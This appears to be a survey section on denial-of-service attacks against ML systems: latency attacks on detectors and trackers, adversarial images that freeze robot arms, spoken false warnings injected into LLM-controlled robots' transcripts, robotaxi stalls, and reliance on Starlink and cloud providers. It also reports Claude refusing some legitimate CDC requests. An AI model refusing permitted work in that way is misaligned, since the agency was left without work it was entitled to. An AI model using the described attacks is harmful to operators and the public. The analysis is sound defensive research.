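*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2025) makes the strongest criticism of this research, concluding that attacks on duplicate removal are "just fantasy" in their current form. Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, also helped develop CP-FREEZER and DetStorm.

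The survey's evaluation method, EVADE, covered the four attacks with public code. The evaluation used 15 models from YOLO, a popular family of detectors, with three sets of pictures and three defences, and considered seven hardware platforms. According to the survey, an altered picture made for one version or size of YOLO did not work on another, so the attacker must know exactly which model the car uses. Two of the attacks each rely on a single pattern that is supposed to work on any picture, but these patterns failed on a different set of pictures, even when both sets showed traffic. The attacks still worked after the model was converted to other file formats. One of them, Overload, also worked after the model was compressed to lower numerical precision, which is common on small computers.

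The main finding on speed is that an attack can slow a YOLO model only so far, because the model can propose at most 25,000 boxes in version 5 and 8,000 in version 8. This limits A in the formula, however clever the attack. When a graphics processor removes the duplicates, exceeding a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds would take more boxes than the model can produce. On an ordinary processor, an attack on version 5 could reach 2 seconds, while one on version 8 stayed below half a second.

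The survey states most of the limits of these findings. EVADE tested one family of detectors. For the speed results, the team timed duplicate removal with artificial numbers of boxes on each platform and did not run every attack on every machine. This method is fair because the time depends mainly on the number of boxes, but the results are calculated from measurements rather than tested directly. The tests did not include DetStorm because its code was not public. EVADE concerns duplicate removal, so it provides no evidence against SlowTrack, which targets the tracker.

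The choice of deadline explains part of the disagreement over whether the delay matters. The survey reports that, under attack, the detector in *Can't Slow me Down* ran at 13 pictures a second on a small Nvidia computer, and that special training brought it back to 43. At 13 pictures a second, each picture takes 77 milliseconds, which is within even the strictest budget in EVADE but misses the 30- and 50-millisecond deadlines used elsewhere. Whether that delay matters depends on the speed of the car and how far ahead it plans.

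On the evidence so far, an attack on duplicate removal alone is a minor threat to a car with a modern detector and a graphics processor. The tracker is a more serious weakness because its work carries over from one picture to the next. Newer detectors that need no duplicate removal do not solve this. In the TrackFlood attack described in the survey, these detectors kept their normal speed but the tracker slowed down. With faint changes to the picture, the whole pipeline took at most 1.5 times as long with the ByteTrack tracker and missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. Changes four times as strong made the pipeline with another tracker up to 13.5 times slower, and it missed every deadline.

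### Where a work cap has to sit

A defender can try to clean the picture before it reaches the detector. Resizing the picture at random cut duplicate-removal time by 90 per cent in one test from the survey, and ordinary JPEG compression removed most phantom boxes in several of EVADE's tests. But an attacker who knows about the cleaning can prepare for it. In a related attack on a system that splits work between a device and the cloud, attackers who prepared in this way defeated all 12 cleaning methods tested.

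A work cap does not depend on recognising the attack, so it applies whether the extra items come from an altered picture, a hostile radio message or tampering with the model itself. The survey describes a tampering attack that changed 31 bits of a detector's stored parameters and slowed it by up to 72 milliseconds.

The cap only helps if it comes before the computationally intensive stage. EVADE describes one that comes after it. Popular YOLO software has a setting for the maximum number of detections, normally 300, but applies this limit only after it has done all the comparisons needed to remove duplicates. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit to 10, the number of boxes under attack fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, but this reduced only the next stage's work.

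Limiting the detector's output does not fully protect the tracker, because the limit applies only to new boxes in each picture and not to the tracks that build up from earlier pictures. SlowTrack therefore still works when the detector can pass on at most 500 boxes.

TrackShield, the defence that Gu and colleagues propose, works inside the tracker. ByteTrack compares tracks with boxes in three rounds, and TrackShield limits the number of each before every round. In the main test, the limits allowed at most 24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564 comparisons per picture. The limits are set by taking the counts that 99 per cent of pictures in normal video stay within and adding a small margin. If a separate monitor detects unusual counts, it restricts new tracks, and if the counts stay unusual in three of five pictures, it deletes tracks that are new or poorly matched.

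The next table shows the results on the Jetson with a 50-millisecond deadline. (The researchers rejected the more common 33 milliseconds because their pipeline exceeded it even without an attack.)

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Tracking time (ms) | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 100% |
| Attack, monitor only | 365.0 | 44.18 | 100% |
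| Attack, caps only | 489.7 | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| Attack, caps and monitor | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7% |

The caps accounted for most of the time saved, although the share of missed deadlines doesn't show this. They cut the tracking time by more than 90 per cent, but the average picture still took about 52 milliseconds, just over the deadline. With the caps alone, 99 per cent of pictures took no more than 58.4 milliseconds, so almost all would have met a deadline of 60. The fall in missed deadlines from 100 per cent to 0.7 per cent is a real result for this computer and this deadline, but it would be different for another combination of the two.

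### What TrackShield leaves uncovered

TrackShield keeps the tracker running on time but does not restore its accuracy. A separate accuracy test used 400 frames of video containing 12,075 labelled appearances of real people and objects. Without an attack, the tracker found 68 per cent of them. Under attack and without a defence, it found 32 per cent and produced nearly 190,000 false detections. With TrackShield, the false detections almost disappeared, but the tracker found only 28 of the 12,075 real appearances.

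This happens partly because the caps keep the boxes with the highest confidence, and the attack gives phantoms high confidence, so real objects are often left out. Deleting new tracks makes the problem worse because it also removes real objects that have just appeared. With that rule relaxed, the tracker still missed more than 95 per cent of the real objects and let in about 6,000 phantoms.

An empty list that arrives on time could be more dangerous than a late one if the car's planning software treats it as an empty road. It is useful only if the car also receives a signal that the list is unreliable, which the caps can provide. At the standard setting, they cut something off in about 11 per cent of normal pictures and in every attacked one, so a long unbroken run of cuts is a good reason to switch to a fallback.

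In normal driving, TrackShield adds about one millisecond of processing per picture and lowers tracking accuracy by about one point, from 57.6 to 56.5 on a standard scale. These effects are small, but the researchers set the caps using the same video on which they tested them. A car that drives from an empty road to a busy crossing would need caps that suit both. The monitor is also sensitive to its settings, and accuracy without an attack fell to 17.4 at the most cautious one. On one of seven videos, the defence probably did more harm than the attack, which raised the number of tracks by only a fifth, while TrackShield cut them from a normal 41.5 to 4.

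TrackShield's caps do not cover all of a tracker's work. The tracker BoT-SORT, for example, can run a second network on each box to recognise objects by their appearance, and it does this before the caps apply. Under attack, tracking took 26.65 seconds per picture without the defence and 10.94 seconds with it, and the second network accounted for about 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds. Each time comes from a single run, but about 11 seconds per picture is clearly too slow for a car.

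An earlier cap, between the detector and the tracker, would also limit that network's work. When TrackFlood's developers tested such a cap, it brought the time back to within 3 per cent of normal against the fainter attack, but with one detector it let through only 42 per cent of the boxes from normal pictures. A cap placed this early has less information about which boxes matter, because they have not yet been matched to existing tracks.

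All the TrackShield results also come from an attack designed against an undefended tracker. An attacker who knows the caps cannot push the number of comparisons above 564, but could target a stage without a cap, or keep every stage just below its limit and still make the total time too long. Separate caps therefore guarantee the deadline only if the longest times that all the stages can take, including those that normally take almost no time, add up to no more than the deadline.

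## Robots and robotaxis stopped by their own caution

A car that stops safely when its perception falls behind is still out of service. An adversary who only wants to take the car out of service can trigger a safety stop without overloading its perception. Robotaxis stop when they lose a connection or are unsure what to do next, and some robots stop when somebody shouts a warning. Gu and colleagues call attacks that exploit this behaviour "denial of action".

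The largest demonstrations of the weakness so far have been accidents.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate there, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a request to a remote-assistance agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. The agent answers the request but doesn't drive the car, which waits until the answer arrives.

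Usually the cars' requests are answered quickly. On 20 December some lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 17:00 the number of requests rose far above normal and the answers came late, so cars waiting for a reply stood in junctions and traffic lanes. At 17:46 the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo about a car that was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. He sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis*.

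On the day of a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic signals that had lost power, so the driving software could evidently handle them. But *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing the company's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of those cars were probably stuck behind other vehicles.

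The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. It probably mistook a count of stoppages for a count of cars. One car can stop many times in an evening, and two months later Waymo had about 3,000 cars across all its cities.

According to SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March 2026, people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response from Waymo.

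In January, Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It disclosed more at the March hearing but still would not give the ratio of remote agents to cars, so outsiders can't calculate how understaffed it was.

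Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they started having problems. That seems right, but the rule that made the cars ask for confirmation was also a design decision. Waymo says it introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. But the company had not adjusted the rule for the many more requests that a larger fleet sends in a larger outage.

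Some stalled robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Answering the cars' requests in the order they arrive doesn't clear a street like that, because the first car to get an answer may be stuck behind cars that are still waiting for one.

Waymo has since changed the rule. In a regional outage, it can now alert the whole fleet that traffic lights are out, and the cars can cross intersections without requesting confirmation. It has also given its emergency-hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency.

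### When questions arrive faster than answers

In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for the 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many agents could take calls from San Francisco in December, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 20 agents serve a city and each needs 30 seconds per question. Together they can answer μ = 40 questions a minute. If the cars send λ questions a minute and λ is greater than μ, the backlog grows steadily, and after t minutes:

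questions waiting = (λ − μ) × t

wait for a new question = (λ/μ − 1) × t

| Questions per minute | Share of capacity | Questions waiting after an hour | Wait for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | about 5 | 8 seconds |
| 44 | 110% | 240 | 6 minutes |
| 50 | 125% | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 80 | 200% | 2,400 | 60 minutes |

(The formulas don't apply to the first row, where the agents keep up. There, cars wait only because questions sometimes arrive in bunches. The figures assume random arrivals and answer times that vary widely.)

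When the cars' questions to staff rise from 36 to 44 a minute, the wait for an answer grows from eight seconds to six minutes. If the staff are already busy, an adversary can therefore cause long delays by making the cars slightly less certain than usual, without having to confuse every car.

The lower rows of the table exaggerate, however, because a waiting car doesn't ask anything else. Suppose the city has N cars and each drives for T minutes between one answer and its next question. Once the agents are fully occupied, the wait stops growing and settles at:

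wait = N/μ − T

If 400 cars each send a question every eight minutes, the agents at first receive 50 a minute, as in the third row. But the wait levels off at 400/40 − 8 = 2 minutes, which is only a nuisance. If jammed junctions make the questions harder, so that an agent needs a minute for each, μ falls to 20 and the wait rises to 12 minutes. Each car then spends 12 minutes of every 20 standing still, so at any moment 60 per cent of the fleet is blocking traffic. The standing cars make the junctions harder to judge, which slows the agents further.

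This may partly explain why San Francisco coped for hours and then quite suddenly got into trouble, but Waymo has not published the data needed to check.

### Cones, floods and Wuhan

Protesters in San Francisco had already stopped robotaxis on purpose in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed where it was until somebody took the cone off. The protesters needed no technical knowledge, and the car's response was defensible, since a car with an unknown object on its bonnet arguably should not drive. The method did not scale well because somebody had to stand next to each car to place a cone, whereas a power cut can trigger the same response in hundreds of cars at once.

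The largest stoppage of 2026 was in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxi service. Police began receiving reports at 20:57 on 31 March that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters (2026) reported, and police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". They said nobody was hurt. A Chinese commentary published 100 days later, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number of cars at 80 to 100 and says some following vehicles ran into them.

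The passengers' accounts suggest that support staff were overwhelmed too. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The passenger then pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault and said it was all right to get out. Another passenger pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and then needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police came.

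Baidu had not published the cause by September. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk" rule and made them stop where they were. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily also thought a safety check had stopped them. No report suggests an attack. If the commentary is right, Wuhan differed from San Francisco in that the cars could not reach the service they depended on, so extra agents would not have got them moving.

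The stop lasted an evening, but Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan, its largest driverless area, on 1 April, and in August returned only to some suburban districts. China also suspended permits for robotaxis for several months, until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). An adversary who caused such a stoppage would probably gain more from the regulator's response than from the traffic jam.

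Waymo cars in San Francisco also ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday, according to Popa (2026) in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*. In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, and the company paused its service in the city, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. The update for dark traffic lights could not have helped in either case, because it addressed only one of the many reasons a car might stop.

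### A picture that freezes a robot arm

Researchers have also stopped robots deliberately, though only in simulation. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. These models need an output to signal that they have finished or that the arm should stay still. Two of the three models tested use a marker that ends a sequence of movements, and the third uses a "do nothing" command. The attack alters the image slightly so that the model produces this output immediately, whatever the instruction is.

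An attacker cannot choose the user's instruction, so the researchers optimised each picture against 20 instructions at once. They also kept swapping synonyms into those instructions to make the robot as hard to freeze as possible. A picture that still worked against the hardest versions would probably also work against instructions not used to optimise it.

Across four sets of simulated tasks, an average of 76.2 per cent of the altered pictures froze the model. The rate was 95.4 per cent for OpenVLA, 73.3 per cent for SpatialVLA and 59.8 per cent for π0. Each pixel was changed by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps. SpatialVLA almost never froze when the limit was one step, but it froze over 95 per cent of the time when the limit was eight or more.

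The "single image" in the abstract worked with many instructions, but the team made the pictures for each model separately, with full knowledge of its design and parameters. The study doesn't show that a picture made for one model freezes another. Much of the effect came from using many varied instructions, as the average was already about 71 per cent without the rewording step.

An attacker would have to know the model completely and alter images between the camera and the computer. Someone with that much access could usually switch the robot off instead. A printed pattern in front of the camera would be more practical, but the researchers did not test one.

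Freezing a robot has two advantages for an attacker over making it do something wrong. The camera's view stays the same, so a picture prepared for one viewpoint keeps working, whereas movement would soon spoil it. A frozen robot also looks just like one that has finished its job or is waiting for the next, so a monitor that watches for strange movements may not react.

### Warnings a robot cannot check

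A false safety warning in ordinary speech is a much simpler attack. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested it on robots controlled by a language model that receives a transcript of nearby sounds. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a loudspeaker within earshot of the robot or control of the speech-to-text service.

The researchers simulated a household robot with four models: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, its current task and the audio transcript. It then chose one of 25 actions. Without an attack, the undefended models stopped in fewer than 0.5 per cent of trials.

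The attack's highest rate of hard stops was 98.3 per cent of trials, for Gemini-3-Flash after three different warnings chosen from the most effective ones. The rates for the other three models after three different warnings were between 79 and 96 per cent. A single warning from the same selection stopped the four models 62 per cent of the time on average. The paper's introduction attributes the 98.3 per cent rate to conversations of several turns, but the highest rate of hard stops in those was 87 per cent, for Qwen3-VL.

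Typical warnings caused far fewer stops. Across all models and defences, the most effective of the 15 phrases stopped the robot 34 per cent of the time and the least effective less than 2 per cent. Direct commands worked better than descriptions of a danger. The most effective descriptions concerned a fault inside the robot that the camera couldn't show. The model could check claims about visible things in the room against the camera image, and it usually ignored those that didn't match.

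Three different warnings helped the attacker, raising the average from 62 to 91 per cent, but the same warning played three times lowered it to 53. Steinberg and Gal hypothesise that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, and the models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Treating them this way would be sensible if the warnings came from different sensors, but here they all come from the same loudspeaker. In the main comparison, two different warnings were between 1.03 and 1.97 times as effective as one repeated warning, less than the 2 to 4 times stated in the paper's summary.

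One experiment counts against safety training as the cause of these stops. A version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training largely removed stopped in 14.5 per cent of trials, compared with 13.8 per cent for the normal version. The models may stop because they are trained to follow instructions of all kinds, including orders to stop. The experiment covered only one model, so others may differ.

In these tests, the researchers inserted the words directly into the transcript instead of playing them aloud, reasonably assuming that software would transcribe clear speech correctly. They also used no physical robot, so the results concern only the model's decisions. A real robot may have a separate motion controller that changes the outcome, and newer models may respond differently.

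Steinberg and Gal also concede that the attack requires the same access as unplugging the robot or standing in its way. This makes it rather pointless against a single warehouse robot. Compromising a transcription service that many robots share is more serious, because one intruder could stop them all without entering the building.

As a defence, Steinberg and Gal tried six instructions telling models to be suspicious. The strictest, to treat all audio as unreliable, cut the average rate of hard stops caused by the five most effective phrases from 68 to 12 per cent. But under that instruction, all four models responded to fewer than 7 per cent of genuine hazards. A real warning and a false one can use exactly the same words, so a model that receives only the words cannot tell them apart.

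Some robots also lost time without making a hard stop. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-VL made a hard stop in only 10 per cent of attacked trials, but in 88 per cent it spent its turn acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its task. It often did the same under that instruction without an attack, and the attack added about 32 percentage points to the total disruption.

### Doubt is easier to cause than error

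Engineers often let a model abstain when it is unsure, either by stopping or by handing the decision to a person. This protects against ordinary mistakes, but it also gives an adversary an easier target.

Take a classifier that chooses between two answers and abstains unless it is at least 90 per cent confident. Classifiers of this kind usually calculate a score first and convert it into a confidence p, with:

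score = ln(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to a score of 2.94, and the 90 per cent threshold to 2.20. An attacker has to lower the score by 0.75 to make the model abstain on a picture it classifies correctly with 95 per cent confidence. To make it give the wrong answer with 90 per cent confidence, the attacker has to lower the score by 5.14, to −2.20, which is nearly seven times as far.

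A stricter threshold makes the model safer against honest mistakes and also easier to stop. At 94 per cent, a change of 0.19 is enough to make it abstain, while a confident error takes a change of 5.70, about 30 times as much. (This assumes that every step of the push is equally hard, which is only roughly true of real models.)

Dark traffic lights were enough to make robotaxis in San Francisco request help, even though the cars went on to cross thousands of junctions successfully. An attacker could trigger the same caution without an adversarial image, since almost anything unusual will do, while causing a particular wrong answer requires a much more carefully designed attack.

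### What each remedy gives up

The most direct remedy for false warnings is to check who is giving them, and this has to happen before the words reach the model. When Steinberg and Gal told their models to obey only registered voices, the five most effective phrases still caused hard stops 58 per cent of the time, because a transcript doesn't show whose voice it was. Labelling the attacker's speech as coming from an unknown speaker helped one model a lot and made two slightly worse. Sending the operator's instructions through a separate text channel worked better, reducing hard stops from overheard speech by a factor of two to four.

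Proper authentication, through a voice check in the audio software or a coded radio button, would probably work even better, but the study did not test it. The drawback is that the robot could ignore a visitor who shouts because its arm is moving towards a child. A physical stop button that works for everyone would partly solve this, though people who can't reach it would still lose some protection. The button can also be abused, but only by someone standing beside the robot, and it stops only that robot.

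A robot could also check a warning against its own instruments. If someone claims that a motor is overheating, a temperature sensor can confirm or refute the claim in a fraction of a second. But the robot's instruments can't detect every danger, and a robot that waits for confirmation will sometimes hit something that only a bystander noticed.

Staged slowing is a compromise between obeying a warning and ignoring it. The robot slows down or restricts its movements while it checks, and stops only if it confirms the danger. When Steinberg and Gal instructed their models to become cautious instead of stopping, hard stops fell from 68 to 24 per cent on average. Disruption of any kind fell less, from 72 to 53 per cent, because repeated slowing also reduces how much a robot gets done. Slowing is less safe than stopping because the robot keeps moving while it checks. A car that drops to 25 km/h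 and takes three seconds to check travels another 21 metres, which is too far if the warning was true. The method therefore suits slow machines with plenty of room around them much better than cars.

Letting the car proceed on its own, as Waymo did for dark traffic lights, removes the queue but also the agent's check on the car's decision. If an agent would have caught one bad decision in every 1,000 crossings, removing that check on 20 December would have meant about seven dangerous crossings, compared with nearly 1,600 long stops and a delayed ambulance. Nobody outside the company can say which is worse without knowing the true rate and how many of the dangerous crossings would have ended in a crash. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, found that all of them refused to disclose even how often their staff step in.

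Driving on when a stop is needed is also a serious failure. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Nobody was hurt, and nothing links this to the change for dark signals, but it shows why a company cannot simply make its cars less cautious everywhere. The message sent to the fleet about an outage also needs strong protection, because anyone who could forge it could make every car in a city less cautious at junctions where the lights are working.

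China is moving towards having cars make more decisions themselves. According to the Chinese commentary on Wuhan, a draft national standard finished in June 2026 requires a car to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that has lost its connection has hardly any alternative. How well the standard works will depend on what the car does on its own, which could still include stopping in the middle of a ring road.

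Hiring more remote staff would give up the least safety but cost the most money. In the queue example, 50 questions a minute would take 25 agents to keep pace and a few more to keep the wait short, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Agents also make mistakes, and can send a car on when it was right to stop. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Agents working through a long backlog will be tempted to answer faster, and probably less accurately.

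None of these remedies determines where a car waits while its software is uncertain. According to Markey's report, cars that can't reach their staff in time typically pull over, but this assumes they can do so without help. A simple backup controller for pulling over, a form of runtime assurance, would help greatly to keep a fleet-wide stop from blocking ambulances, although the manoeuvre can itself cause a collision.

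If the service is suspended early, as Koopman advises, the cars can park while traffic is still moving and the agents still have time to answer. Waymo did eventually tell its fleet to pull over, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. An early suspension may leave passengers to find another way home through a dark city. It also gives an attacker the shutdown they wanted, although the cars are parked at the kerb instead of stopped in junctions.

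## Losing the satellite link, the data centre or the hosted model

Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan apparently stopped because they could not reach a distant cloud platform. Many ML-enabled systems similarly rely on a satellite network to carry commands, a commercial data centre to store data, or another company's computers to run the model. These systems can fail even when everything their owners control is working.

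### Two and a half hours without Starlink

Much of the Ukrainian front communicates through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025, and its forces valued them partly because they resisted jamming. At 22:41 on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down "across the entire front", according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Service returned at about 01:05 the next morning.

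*Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice-president, who blamed the outage on a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. The satellites and terminals were presumably intact, but they are of little use without that software. Resistance to jamming didn't help either, because jamming didn't cause the outage.

Brovdi wrote that units had carried out combat missions without a video feed and had used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander, speaking anonymously, said their unit had postponed several operations. Neither gave a count of lost missions. Pilots normally control FPV drones by direct radio, so most of these drones could probably still fly. The missing feed was probably the one that carries their video to headquarters.

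Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system collects video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, said that without an internet connection "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests this is too strong, because missions continued, though with worse information. Ukrainian officials say Russian troops also use Starlink widely, so the outage may have hurt both sides.

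### Drone boats adrift off California

In August 2025 another global Starlink outage interrupted a US Navy test and left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off the Californian coast for almost an hour, according to NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*, a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents. The Navy intends such boats for a possible conflict with China. Drifting is fairly safe in a test area, but it would make the boats easy targets off a hostile coast.

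Even when Starlink was working, it had struggled in Navy tests that April to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once. A Navy safety report concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also found fault with Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. More connections dropped in the weeks before the August outage, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

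A shared link can become unusable without failing. If it carries 100 megabits a second and each boat sends 6 megabits of video a second, it has room for sixteen boats. A seventeenth would exceed the limit, and the video may deteriorate for all of them unless the network gives some boats priority.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argued that the benefits of Starlink, which is cheap and available almost everywhere, outweigh the risk of an outage. That is a good reason to use Starlink, but it doesn't justify relying on it alone.

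### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

A data centre is harder to replace than a satellite connection. On 1 March 2026, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli strikes, unidentified objects hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). SC Media reported that firefighters cut the power to the building and its backup generators, which normally keep a data centre running during a power cut.

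The next day AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two data centres in the Emirates and that another drone had landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

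About 60 AWS services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The failures quickly affected the public, with EnterpriseAM reporting outages or slow service at the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery service Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay.

Banks also had problems. International Business Times UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* lists delays at Emirates NBD and intermittent faults at First Abu Dhabi Bank. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and contact centre. According to The News International, it blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" without directly linking this to AWS, but the timing makes a link very likely.

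AWS divides each cloud region into separate sites called availability zones, so that customers who spread their work across several zones can keep running if one fails. The Emirates region has three zones, and the strikes impaired two. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that standard cloud redundancy failed because the damage hit several sites at once. If each zone had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day, two or more would fail together on about three days in a million. That estimate doesn't apply when an attacker targets several zones, because their failures are no longer independent.

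Companies that could move to AWS regions in Europe, the United States or Asia soon came back online. EnterpriseAM restored its website this way, and its staff recovered some missing data by hand from local systems. The damaged region recovered far more slowly. On 24 March AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). At the end of April its status page still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted, as Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported.

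In September, AWS said it could not restart several damaged sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, or restore data that customers had stored only there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). AWS said most customers had resumed operations elsewhere using backups or data that remained accessible. It did not say how many had permanently lost data.

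There is no public evidence that Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE stopped a military system that uses machine learning. The US military runs the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on AWS, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

### What a supplier can switch off

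A supplier can cause a similar loss without damaging anything. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine in 2022, while Ukrainian forces were counter-attacking there. SpaceX operates the network, so it could cut coverage without physical access to the terminals.

With a machine-learning model, the supplier's power depends mainly on where the model runs.

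| Arrangement | What the supplier can stop | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier runs the model on computers it controls | All use, at once, by closing the account | Nothing, unless the customer has another model |
| The customer runs a copy on a closed network | New versions and technical support | The installed version |

In either arrangement, the supplier's training can also make the model refuse some tasks. This happened by accident in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem.

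### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court over how much control a supplier keeps. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

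The government's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which made him worry that the company might make its software stop working.

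Thayer (2026), who supported the government's position, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of an essential model reserves control over lawful military uses. This objection applies even if the supplier never sabotages the model. A commander who doesn't know whether a supplier's ban covers a task may hesitate to plan around the model, even if it never fails.

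Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it on classified networks, Newsday reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and its usage policy for the Pentagon is a contract term that it has no technical means to enforce. A monitoring program in the government version of Claude records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the program cannot intervene.

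The government did not rebut this evidence. An installed model also doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the military operation.

On 27 August the California court set the designation aside as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted that the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining claim was that Anthropic could not be trusted.

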